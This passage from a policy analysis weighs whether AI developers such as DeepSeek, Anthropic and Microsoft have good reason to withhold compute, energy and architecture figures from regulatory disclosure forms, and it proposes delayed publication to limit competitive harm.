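With AI totals, a developer can be more specific by naming the equation and the other figures a competitor would need, calculating the resulting range, and saying what the competitor would gain. By that test, DeepSeek would have had good reason to withhold its table on network designs if it had wanted to keep its batch size secret. Anthropic would have had little reason to withhold its half-year compute expense, because that figure leaves the compute of any single run very uncertain.

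Whether to withhold energy figures is a closer call. They give a rough estimate of training compute, and for an open-weight model, whose parameter count is known, they also give a rough token count. For a closed model, they don't show how the developer divided compute between parameters and tokens. Developers of closed models therefore have a weaker argument for withholding energy figures than developers of open ones, yet Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the ten companies that disclosed none.

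Developers can fairly reply that nobody can list every way a disclosed figure might later be combined with other information. A company that published its training compute in 2025, thinking outsiders could not work out its model's size, would have faced Bojie Li's recall test in 2026. But the harm from a leaked total also has to be large enough to matter. For example, copying Microsoft's sparsity ratio would have saved very little compute for a rival that planned to run the same experiments.

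Delaying publication would reduce the harm further, because competitors gain less from an old recipe. Signatories must already keep each version of the form for ten years after a model's release, so the Commission could ask them to publish the exact figures after two or three years.
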